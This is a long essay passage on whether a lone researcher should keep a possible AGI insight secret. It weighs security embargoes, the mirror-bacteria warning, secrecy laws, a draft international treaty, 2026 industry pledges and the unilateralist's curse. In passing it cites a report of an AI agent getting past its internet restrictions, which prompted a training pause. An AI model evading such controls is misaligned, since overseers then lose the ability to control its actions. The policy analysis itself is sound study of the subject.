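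Other researchers found the same flaws during the embargo. *Meltdown* (Lipp et al., 2018) credits three teams with discovering Meltdown independently: Horn, a group at Graz University of Technology in Austria, and two engineers at the German company Cyberus. Paul Kocher, an independent researcher, found Spectre separately with several colleagues. The later teams also reported to the chip designers and waited, and all of them received credit when the details came out. Coming second therefore did them far less harm than it does a structural biologist, so they had much less reason to hurry.

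Everyone who found the flaws had an obvious place to report them. Intel could privately tell each new finder that others already knew and that a fix was coming. But someone with an insight that could lead to AGI has to guess how many others have it, partly because nobody is in a position to count them.

The embargoed secret leaked mainly through the fix. Linux is an operating system whose code anyone can read, so its developers had to make their changes in public. Late in 2017 they rushed through a large change that slowed computers down, and they said little about why. On December 26 an AMD engineer asked them to exempt his company's chips, explaining that they did not allow certain "speculative" memory references. Readers could infer from this which feature of the other chips to investigate, and by January 3 outsiders were reproducing the attack.

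The companies in the embargo also decided who was left out. Several smaller cloud companies had no time to prepare, and Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the US government's computer emergency team before the press reports appeared.

An embargo on a security flaw works because the flaw becomes much less dangerous once a fix is ready. Nobody can write a fix for an AGI insight, and since nobody makes AGI yet, people who have the insight have no manufacturer to report it to. The embargo would have to end on an arbitrary date or when safety research reached some agreed standard, which nobody can schedule. A two-year embargo could gain up to two years if everyone who had the insight joined, but might gain nothing if one of them refused.

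### The biologists who studied mirror bacteria in private

A group of biologists held back a concern about mirror bacteria for nearly three years while they worked out whether it was justified. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation then awarded $4 million to one group of researchers.

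Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape. They might not recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread without limit. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, studied this risk with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described it over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, who could not reassure him either. Zimmer (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy then brought these specialists together with people who had been trying to build mirror cells.

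During late 2023 and early 2024, the organisers presented experts with the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asked them to refute it. One of them, Kate Adamala, had shared the foundation's grant and had a professional interest in the claim being wrong, but she became convinced it was right. In the second half of 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, and they reached the Chinese government indirectly. That December they published a warning in the journal Science, with a 299-page technical report. According to two of them, writing in Think Global Health, 38 people signed it, including two Nobel laureates.

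This is close to the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues rank highest, in which everyone who could act pools their evidence. The biologists could use it because a leak in 2023 would have revealed that some experts were worried, but not how to build a mirror bacterium. The goal of making mirror life was already public, and BBC Science Focus notes that scientists first warned about it in 1992.

The biologists published because they thought well-meaning scientists would otherwise keep working towards mirror bacteria unaware of the danger, as McMillan and Abelson were when they published on neptunium. They also judged that building one would take many skilled people, years of work and a large budget, so a malicious reader could do little with the warning soon. Neither reason applies well to an AGI insight. AI researchers have heard the general warnings, and many want AGI anyway. If Byrnes is right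 about the gaming chip, a reader could act on the insight almost immediately. A warning about a specific method would also reveal which method experts think would work, whereas the biologists' warning named a goal that everybody already knew.

In response to the warning, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror life. In 2025 a conference on the future of biotechnology produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless later research convincingly showed it would be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and in March 2026 a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General issued a brief on the risks.

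By February 2026, however, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed, because a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life seemed to him a simple request. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, said that scientists and officials tended to trust self-regulation at first, but that many of the experts doubted the existing rules after her team took them through some plausible scenarios.

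Scientists also disagree about where a ban should begin. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they could produce useful drugs, and he considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. Others think the original warning exaggerated the danger, because immune systems already recognise some sugars that occur in both forms.

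Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that recent progress could bring mirror life sooner than the fifteen years that seemed likely in 2024. One example is SpudCell, a synthetic cell announced in July that can feed, grow and copy itself. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gives a range of ten to thirty years. Biologists met in Singapore in the autumn of 2026 to discuss the problem, and the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for suppliers to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

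Funders and suppliers can restrain biologists because mirror life research requires grants and specialised materials. They would have much less influence over an LLM sceptic. The anonymous commenter on LessWrong could have paid for a first attempt without asking anyone.

### What the law can forbid

Governments can order people to keep quiet, and the United States has two legal tools designed for ideas that private citizens come up with on their own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss both as precedents for restricting AI research.

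Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, government agencies can have a secrecy order placed on a patent application that affects national security. The order can forbid the inventor to publish the invention, describe it to anyone or even use it. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and hundreds have covered encryption over the decades. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after his university protested.

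The Act also lets inventors claim compensation, which is close to what Szilárd wanted for young physicists who gave up publishing. But a secrecy order applies only to someone who has filed for a patent, so it doesn't cover researchers who keep their ideas private or stop others from posting theirs on a forum before any official reads them.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further by making "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and most information about producing nuclear fuel secret by default, until officials decide to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment somebody has the idea, even if they have never worked for the government or seen a classified document. On paper, this is the only American rule of its kind that would cover an unaffiliated researcher who tells no one.

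It is still unclear whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources and conversations with scientists. The government sued, and in March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. American courts rarely allow the government to stop speech in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

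The magazine appealed, but in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published the article in its November issue. Scher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court therefore never had to decide whether the born-secret rule violates the right to free speech.

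The injunction kept Morland silent for about six months, but it could not cover anyone the government didn't know about. The lawsuit also drew attention to his article and suggested that he had got something important right, much as Matasano's post did for Flake's guess about the DNS flaw. If a government went to court over a paper on a new learning algorithm, it would likewise alert every AI company to the paper's importance.

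A born-secret rule for AI would also need a workable definition of what it covers. A reader can usually tell whether a document is about making atomic weapons, but even the author of a small experiment on how a network learns may not know whether it is a step towards AGI or an ordinary student project. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes finds it hard to imagine officials treating such papers like nuclear secrets, even if that would be wise. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, failed to stop it from spreading, and then lost in court.

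Byrnes probably means encryption. US export rules used to treat strong encryption software much like a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, but it withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case for treating published code as protected speech is strong but less settled than Byrnes suggests. No court has considered an algorithm that the government could plausibly describe as a threat to everyone's survival.

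### A treaty that covers research

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would try to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

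They would also restrict research, because limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. A single idea can also cause a sudden drop. By the same estimate, the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

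If Byrnes's estimates are right, much would depend on the research ban, because inspectors could track every large data centre in the world and still miss the training of an AGI. His guess about training one from scratch works out at roughly 2 × 10²² operations. The agreement would require approval for such a run but would not ban it for its size. He also expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which is within the limit for unmonitored sites. At half their peak speed, ten of these chips would finish the run in six or seven weeks.

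Under the draft, member countries would forbid their citizens to carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. An international body would decide what to ban, and could extend the list beyond LLMs to other approaches, including AI modelled on the brain. Each country would monitor researchers in nearby fields, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, which is few enough to keep track of. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that verifying a research ban would be difficult. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI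 work from dangerous work.

Each country in the agreement would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, so a lone researcher who stumbled on a hazardous insight would have somewhere to take it. However, the country would share these reports with the international body, where every member country has a representative. Unless that body limited who could read them, one report could spread the insight to dozens of people, some of them working for governments that might secretly want AGI. A detailed public list of banned topics would also show researchers outside the agreement where to look.

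Byrnes doubts that governments would produce a useful list. He says that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful already describes the work in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He thinks they are sincere, and expects them to convince regulators as they have convinced themselves. People who campaign against LLMs may even help these researchers, who can claim to be on the same side.

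Scher and colleagues respond to the general difficulty by starting with funding and publication, reasoning that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This seems right for people who depend on universities and conferences, who would gain less from disclosing an idea if doing so put their careers at risk. But Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

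### Do the 2026 pledges cover ideas?

AI companies made several commitments in 2026 to slow down or accept more oversight, but as reported in the press, none restricts what researchers may think about, share or publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, according to "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (ANI, September 2026). Coordination on pace could include an agreement to withhold algorithms, but the companies have not announced one. Byrnes would like governments to state publicly that companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, which would make such an agreement easier.

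OpenAI's pause that month covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models ("OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs", Press Trust of India, September 2026). As reported, it did not stop staff from working on new algorithms. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 deals with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee ("White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs", Forbes, September 2026).

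These measures make sense if the danger comes from large models that companies already know how to build. If LLM sceptics are right, the measures may do little, or even some harm if they push researchers towards new algorithms, as Byrnes feared a pause on giant experiments would. Evaluators inside a company could also learn what it has discovered, though a few carefully chosen people would add little to a staff of thousands.

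### Which designs reach an unaffiliated researcher

| Institution | Holders covered | Effect on the gain from disclosing | New people who learn the idea | Who remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company review | Employees | Lowers it while they stay | Few | Independent researchers, other companies, former staff |
| Embargo on a software flaw | Anyone who reports to the maker | Lowers it, because finders share the credit | Many, at every company that helps with the repair | Finders who don't report |
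| Private study, as for mirror bacteria | Invited experts | Lowers it if funders act on the result | Dozens | Anyone not invited or not persuaded |
| Invention secrecy order | Patent applicants | Lowers it through penalties, and may pay compensation | A few officials | Anyone who doesn't apply |
| "Born secret" law | Everyone in the country, on paper | Lowers it through penalties | Officials, and the public if a case draws attention | People abroad and people nobody has noticed |
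| MIRI team's draft agreement | Everyone in member countries, on paper | Lowers it through penalties and lost funding | Possibly representatives of every member country | Other countries and small hidden projects |
| 2026 pacing pledges | The companies that made them | None | A few evaluators or auditors | Everyone else |

Only the laws and the draft agreement would apply to unaffiliated researchers without their consent, and officials would usually not find these researchers until the idea was public. To reach them earlier, an institution has to give them a reason to come forward. The software embargo does this best, because people who report a flaw get credit, learn that a repair is under way, and can trust the software's maker to want the flaw kept secret.

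Someone could set up a similar office for AGI insights. A researcher would send in a description, and a few trusted readers would record its date, judge whether the idea was dangerous, and promise to vouch publicly for the submission if the idea came out. The readers could also recognise when two researchers had submitted the same idea. Hashes can't do this, since two people would never describe an idea in exactly the same words. The office would have to be careful about what it told these researchers. News that others had the idea and were keeping quiet might reassure a researcher who feared being beaten to publication, but it would also suggest that the idea was good.

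Whether the office helped would depend on how discreet its readers were. Suppose that ten people have an idea and each has a λ of 2%, so that silence lasts five years on average. Six of them register, and the promise of later credit halves their λ. If the office has three readers with a λ of 0.1% each, the average silence rises to seven years. If the readers are only as discreet as the original ten, with a λ of 2% each, the average stays at five years.

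The readers would also need to understand the ideas well enough to judge them, so they would be the kind of people AI companies most want to hire. The office would have to pay them well, keep them from working for those companies for years afterwards, and persuade independent researchers that it wasn't collecting ideas for a government or a company. Even then, it would attract mainly people who were already inclined to stay silent, because someone who wants AGI sooner would have no reason to write to it.

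## What silence costs, and when it is the wrong choice

An office that protects secret ideas is useful only if the ideas are better kept secret. Byrnes argues that his ideas are, whether or not they are right, because the world loses nothing when a wrong idea stays private. But a wrong idea can do harm in private, and safety researchers may badly need a right one.

### If the idea is wrong

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes urges people to prepare for brain-like AGI. He also states that LLMs will never become superintelligent, but declines to argue for it there. Readers who take his advice rely partly on reasons they can't examine. If those reasons are bad, readers may spend years preparing for the wrong kind of AI, while the people who could have spotted the mistake never see the reasoning. Secrecy does harm even if the reasons are good, because the many safety researchers who expect LLMs to succeed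 have less cause to reconsider.

The anonymous commenter with the stored predictions received this complaint on LessWrong in 2025. One reader thought it unhealthy to call an idea terrifying and then refuse to explain it, since other users could refute a bad idea if they saw it. Somebody also asked for a date by which the commenter would admit to being wrong. Another reader couldn't tell whether this was an honest report of a good argument or a rumour that spreads because it frightens people, and so mostly ignored it, which the commenter thought was the right response.

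One person's hint that they know the missing piece for AGI is easy to ignore. But when a dozen people drop such hints, readers may conclude that the secret is real and widely known, even if the dozen have different ideas and all of them are wrong. Readers may not learn soon that they were mistaken. The commenter said that their models of an AI disaster and of AI fizzling out make many of the same predictions for the next few years.

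The commenter replied that timing matters even if somebody will eventually find the idea, just as they would rather die of cancer in twelve months than in six. This is a good answer to people who think silence is pointless because discovery is inevitable. It doesn't answer the complaint about correction, because keeping a wrong idea secret delays nothing. It also assumes that the delay does no harm, but a patient who gained six months by hiding the symptoms from every doctor might also lose the chance of a cure.

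The either-way argument sets the value of correcting a wrong idea to zero. To see how much depends on this, we can measure everything in months of delay. If the idea is right, which has probability *p*, publishing it brings AGI forward by *m* months but helps safety research as much as *g* extra months would. If the idea is wrong, having other people correct it is worth *b* months. Publishing is then better if

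(1 − *p*)*b* + *pg* > *pm*

This example uses invented values, *b* = 1 and *g* = 2. If publishing a correct idea would bring AGI forward by twelve months, the holder should publish only if *p* is below about 9%. For three months, the limit rises to 50%. For two months or less, publishing is better however confident the holder is. Setting *b* at a whole month is surely too high for correcting a private theory that nobody else acts on, but it may be about right for a theory that guides part of a research field.

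### Preparing for an AI that nobody will describe

Byrnes thinks safety researchers will have very little time once the new kind of AI attracts attention. He expects it to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. So he thinks researchers need to work out alignment (how to give an AI the goals its developers intend) and ways to test the new AI in isolation before it looks important. He doesn't expect early versions to help much, because by the time they can do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence will be the easier task.

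He faces a dilemma, which he partly acknowledges. If word gets out about how the new AI works, he expects progress to become too fast for anyone to use the remaining time. But if the people who know keep quiet, the public can't evaluate the risks and few researchers can work on aligning it.

Whether silence is better for safety research depends on how much publication would speed up AGI and how useful preparation is without the idea. Suppose that AGI arrives in ten years if the holder keeps quiet, and that safety researchers learn the idea one year before. If the holder publishes today, AGI arrives in seven years, but researchers know the idea the whole time. Let *a* be the value of a year's preparation without the idea, as a fraction of a year's preparation with it. Silence then gives researchers the equivalent of 9*a* + 1 years of preparation with the idea, and publication gives them 7,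 so silence is better only if *a* is above two-thirds. If publication would bring AGI forward by one year instead of three, *a* would have to be above eight-ninths.

Byrnes has reason to think that *a* is high for his own work. Anyone can study the brain now, and he works on the safety of a broad class of systems that learn a model of the world and use it to choose actions that earn rewards. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he writes that, for safety, it doesn't matter much whether such a system uses deep neural networks or something closer to the brain. But he also doubts that much of the discussion about aligning LLMs would stay relevant to other kinds of AI. He estimates that nearly everyone in the field works on aligning LLMs, and for them *a* may be quite low. His silence could therefore harm them a great deal, even though it does him little harm.

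Secrecy can also cut short an argument that safety researchers need to settle. One critic of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* expects weak versions of a new kind of AI to come first, perhaps combined with LLMs, which would make progress more gradual. The critic points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet developing them took years. If progress would be this gradual, publishing a compact idea would do less damage than Byrnes fears, and researchers would have more warning. The critic accepts that infohazards may prevent Byrnes from arguing for his view. That is a fair reason for silence, but it leaves other people to choose between two very different plans without hearing one side's best reasons.

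Small closed groups are also probably too small for safety research, which includes studying how networks learn, building software to test and monitor them, and drafting rules that countries can agree on. A few trusted insiders can't do all of this, and they may spend much of their time deciding what everyone else is allowed to see. It is also impossible to reliably pick the right insiders in advance. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he published special relativity in 1905, and he would have had little to work with if the professors at a few universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves.

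Critics of secrecy in AI safety point to 2012, when a network called AlexNet started the boom in deep learning. If that year's experts had shared later advances only with each other, most of the people who have since improved the technology could not have entered the field. This is a good argument for openness in safety research, but it also implies that secrecy about algorithms would have slowed AI enormously, which is what Byrnes wants. The difficult cases are ideas that would help both safety research and AI development.

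People who withhold ideas also get almost no feedback on their judgement of what is dangerous. Somebody who hides harmless ideas for ten years may never learn that they were harmless, because nobody else sees the ideas and nothing bad happens.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on AI 2027, argues in detail against secrecy by companies. He estimated that leading companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects companies to hide AGI for longer, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.

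A few dozen people would then have to make sure that the world's most powerful AI systems were safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI with the wrong goals that this group believes is safe. Even if they got the goals right, a handful of people would have unprecedented power and might be tempted to use it to avoid being held to account.

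He compares this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from Soviet spies. In his words, Stalin "was more informed about the Manhattan project than Congress". Secrecy of this kind can prevent oversight and still fail to keep the work from rivals.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would make companies race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He wants them to publish what their best internal systems can do, along with a safety case, which is a written argument for why those systems don't endanger the public. He doesn't want them to release their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. At least ten thousand outside researchers would have monitored access to the models, and employees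 could criticise the safety case in public without permission. He guesses that this would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would be a small step in this direction.

Some of these arguments also apply to one person with an idea. The argument about mistakes applies more strongly, because a company has a few dozen people to check its judgement and one person may have nobody. The argument about power mostly doesn't apply, because someone who keeps an idea secret and builds nothing gains no power from it. The claim that rivals are racing anyway applies only if they are racing towards the same idea. Byrnes thinks most of them aren't, but the anonymous commenter believed that several groups, including at least one leading company, were already working on the commenter's idea.

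Kokotajlo's compromise is harder to apply to a new algorithm. A company can describe what a model does while keeping its weights secret, but a description of the algorithm is itself the dangerous part. Someone who keeps the algorithm secret can still describe how a system built on it would probably behave and why it might be unsafe.

Kokotajlo's argument applies most directly to Byrnes's own hope for a slower transition, which requires excellent secrecy about the algorithms and one group far ahead of everyone else. This is nearly the arrangement Kokotajlo warns against. If an LLM sceptic's silence helps keep the algorithms secret until one careful group builds AGI, the world will depend on that group's judgement, and few outsiders will be able to tell whether that judgement is good.

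### Does history favour people who act alone?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle of conformity does poorly when they test it on the past. Mavericks often brought about what people now regard as progress, against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. They call it "embarrassing for our argumentation" that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

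"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several reasons why acting alone seems to have turned out well in the past. History may flatter people who acted alone, because we remember their successes better than their failures. Scholars may also have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse did good by offsetting that error. Or humanity may have been lucky. Luck could explain even centuries of success, because the many decisions to pursue new knowledge may amount to a single large bet on science, and one bet can easily succeed even if it was unwise.

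Whether people should adopt the principle now depends on which reply is right. If the past was lucky, they should. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, and people are still too deferential, adopting the principle could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to replacing only one of a pair of old moccasins with a new boot.

In the model, five holders do best if each discloses only when their evidence points to a value above about 1.13. If fear of disapproval already makes them require 0.8, and they add the full correction to that, each requires 1.93. Compared with the ideal threshold, this lowers the chance of a harmful disclosure (*V\** = −1) from 8% to about 1%, but it also lowers the chance of a good one (*V\** = +1) from 95% to 62%. Holders who are already timid should add only the difference between their current threshold and the ideal one, which here is about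 0.33.

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists have become much less deferential since Galileo's time, so the curse may matter more now. *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good* disagrees, arguing that the pressure to conform is permanent. People still go along with the group, stay loyal to their friends, and punish dissenters by suing them or denying them funding and promotion. It also notes that the 2016 version of Bostrom and colleagues' paper dropped Galileo and most of the discussion of science. Its own examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Others are Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

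These people deserve their reputations, but none of them had to decide whether to release something that nobody could take back. The model assumes that everyone involved is trying to serve the common good, which wasn't true of the people Schindler and Tubman defied. Any hospital could have tried hand-washing and stopped if it didn't work. Petrov's decision helped prevent an irreversible act.

The essay grants that weapons technology calls for more caution, but claims that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in its spread because the harms are widely understood. The Progressive's article about the hydrogen bomb is a counterexample. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the magazine's staff knew the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb. They published it because they thought secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny and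 fuelled the Cold War. In AI, people don't even agree that earlier AGI would be harmful, so a well-meaning person could misjudge the harm more easily than the magazine's staff could.

The essay recommends arguing about specific harms instead of relying on a general rule against acting alone. That is sensible for most decisions, but an LLM sceptic can follow it only in part, because explaining the specific harm of an idea may require explaining the idea.

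### Whistleblowers and powerful groups

A norm of conformity can also help groups that should not be cooperating. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by pulling out. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him, without deferring to the others. They concede that the norm would probably have stopped Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, unless the vote he imagined included the public.

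A comment under *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* seems to give a better answer. Many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak would do harm. The same reasoning is useful in AI. If ten engineers at a company know of a danger but would all lose their jobs or valuable shares by speaking, an eleventh should learn little from their silence, and much more from the silence of someone with nothing to lose.

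A count of opinions can also mislead when many people are influenced by the same person. Another commenter imagines a population in which 90% take their opinions from a single guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers but agree that the guru is wrong. The dissenters' agreement is stronger evidence than the followers' because the dissenters usually disagree with each other, yet a head count would treat the guru's view as the consensus and the dissenters as reckless. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

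Whistleblowers in AI can often report a danger without revealing the method behind it. An engineer who believes that a company is secretly training a dangerous system can describe what the system did in tests, who ignored the results, and what the company told the public. Competitors would still learn that something works, which is useful to them, but staying silent to prevent this also protects the company from regulators and voters. Kokotajlo expects companies to bring the White House into their plans early, so that a later whistleblower looks like a traitor. A norm that treated every leak about AGI as a breach of safety would make it easier to portray whistleblowers this way.

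### When the most fearful person decides

Some insights would help safety research much more than they would help anyone build AGI. For these, the risk is the reversed curse, which arises when everyone must consent to publication.

If three co-authors have a result with a true value of +1 and any of them can stop the paper, they will wrongly suppress it 40% of the time, compared with 7% if they decide by majority. An author who wants to stop the paper should treat the other two's support for publishing as evidence that the fear is exaggerated.

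A community can create the same problem informally. If everyone stops discussing an idea once one respected person calls it an infohazard, that person has a veto that nobody agreed to give them. The claim is also hard to challenge, because defending the idea would require describing it.

Caution is still reasonable when an author claims that an insight mainly helps safety, because many researchers trying to replace LLMs sincerely say the same of their work. The claim is more convincing if the idea would be little use to someone who didn't care about safety, such as a test that detects deception but doesn't improve the system being tested.

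### Publishing everything, a part, or nothing

Full disclosure works best when the person with the idea doubts it, when somebody else is about to publish it, or when other people could use it to reduce the danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, engineers often discussed weaknesses that experts knew about and the public didn't. If someone could fix a weakness, publicising it was usually better, but nobody had a good rule for those that nobody could fix. The danger from an AGI insight might be fixable, in a loose sense, if using the insight required a huge data centre that governments could monitor, but not if a gaming chip were enough.

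Silence works best when the idea is probably right, few other people are close to it, anyone could use it cheaply, and safety researchers can prepare reasonably well without it. If any of these conditions fails, the case for silence is much weaker. Someone who has such an idea and can't say which safety work secrecy would hurt should probably ask a trusted safety researcher before assuming it would hurt none.

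Many cases fall in between, and there the holder can publish part of what they know:

| What the holder reveals | What safety researchers gain | What builders gain |
|---|---|---|
| A date or result that would make the holder give up the idea | A way to judge the holder's claims | Almost nothing |
| That LLMs lack some ability | A reason to plan for other kinds of AI | Little, since many sceptics have said so |
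| How the new system might misbehave | Dangers to study and tests to design | Some clues about its design |
| What kind of learning it uses | Simple versions to experiment on | A much narrower search |
| The algorithm | The real system to study | Most of what they need |

It makes sense to start at the top of the table, because a holder can reveal more later but can't take anything back. The first row has so little downside that refusing it is hard to defend. The commenter could have said which public result would change their mind without describing the breakthrough they were thinking of. The third row requires the most judgement, because a useful warning about how a system might go wrong often reveals something about how it works.

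Byrnes already practises partial disclosure. He describes publicly the kind of AI he expects and the dangers he sees in it, and he publishes much of his safety research, but he withholds his more specific ideas about how to build such AI. This seems about right if a gaming chip is enough for AGI. If it isn't, he could share more of his reasoning at less risk, and the researchers he wants to persuade would be more likely to find his mistakes.
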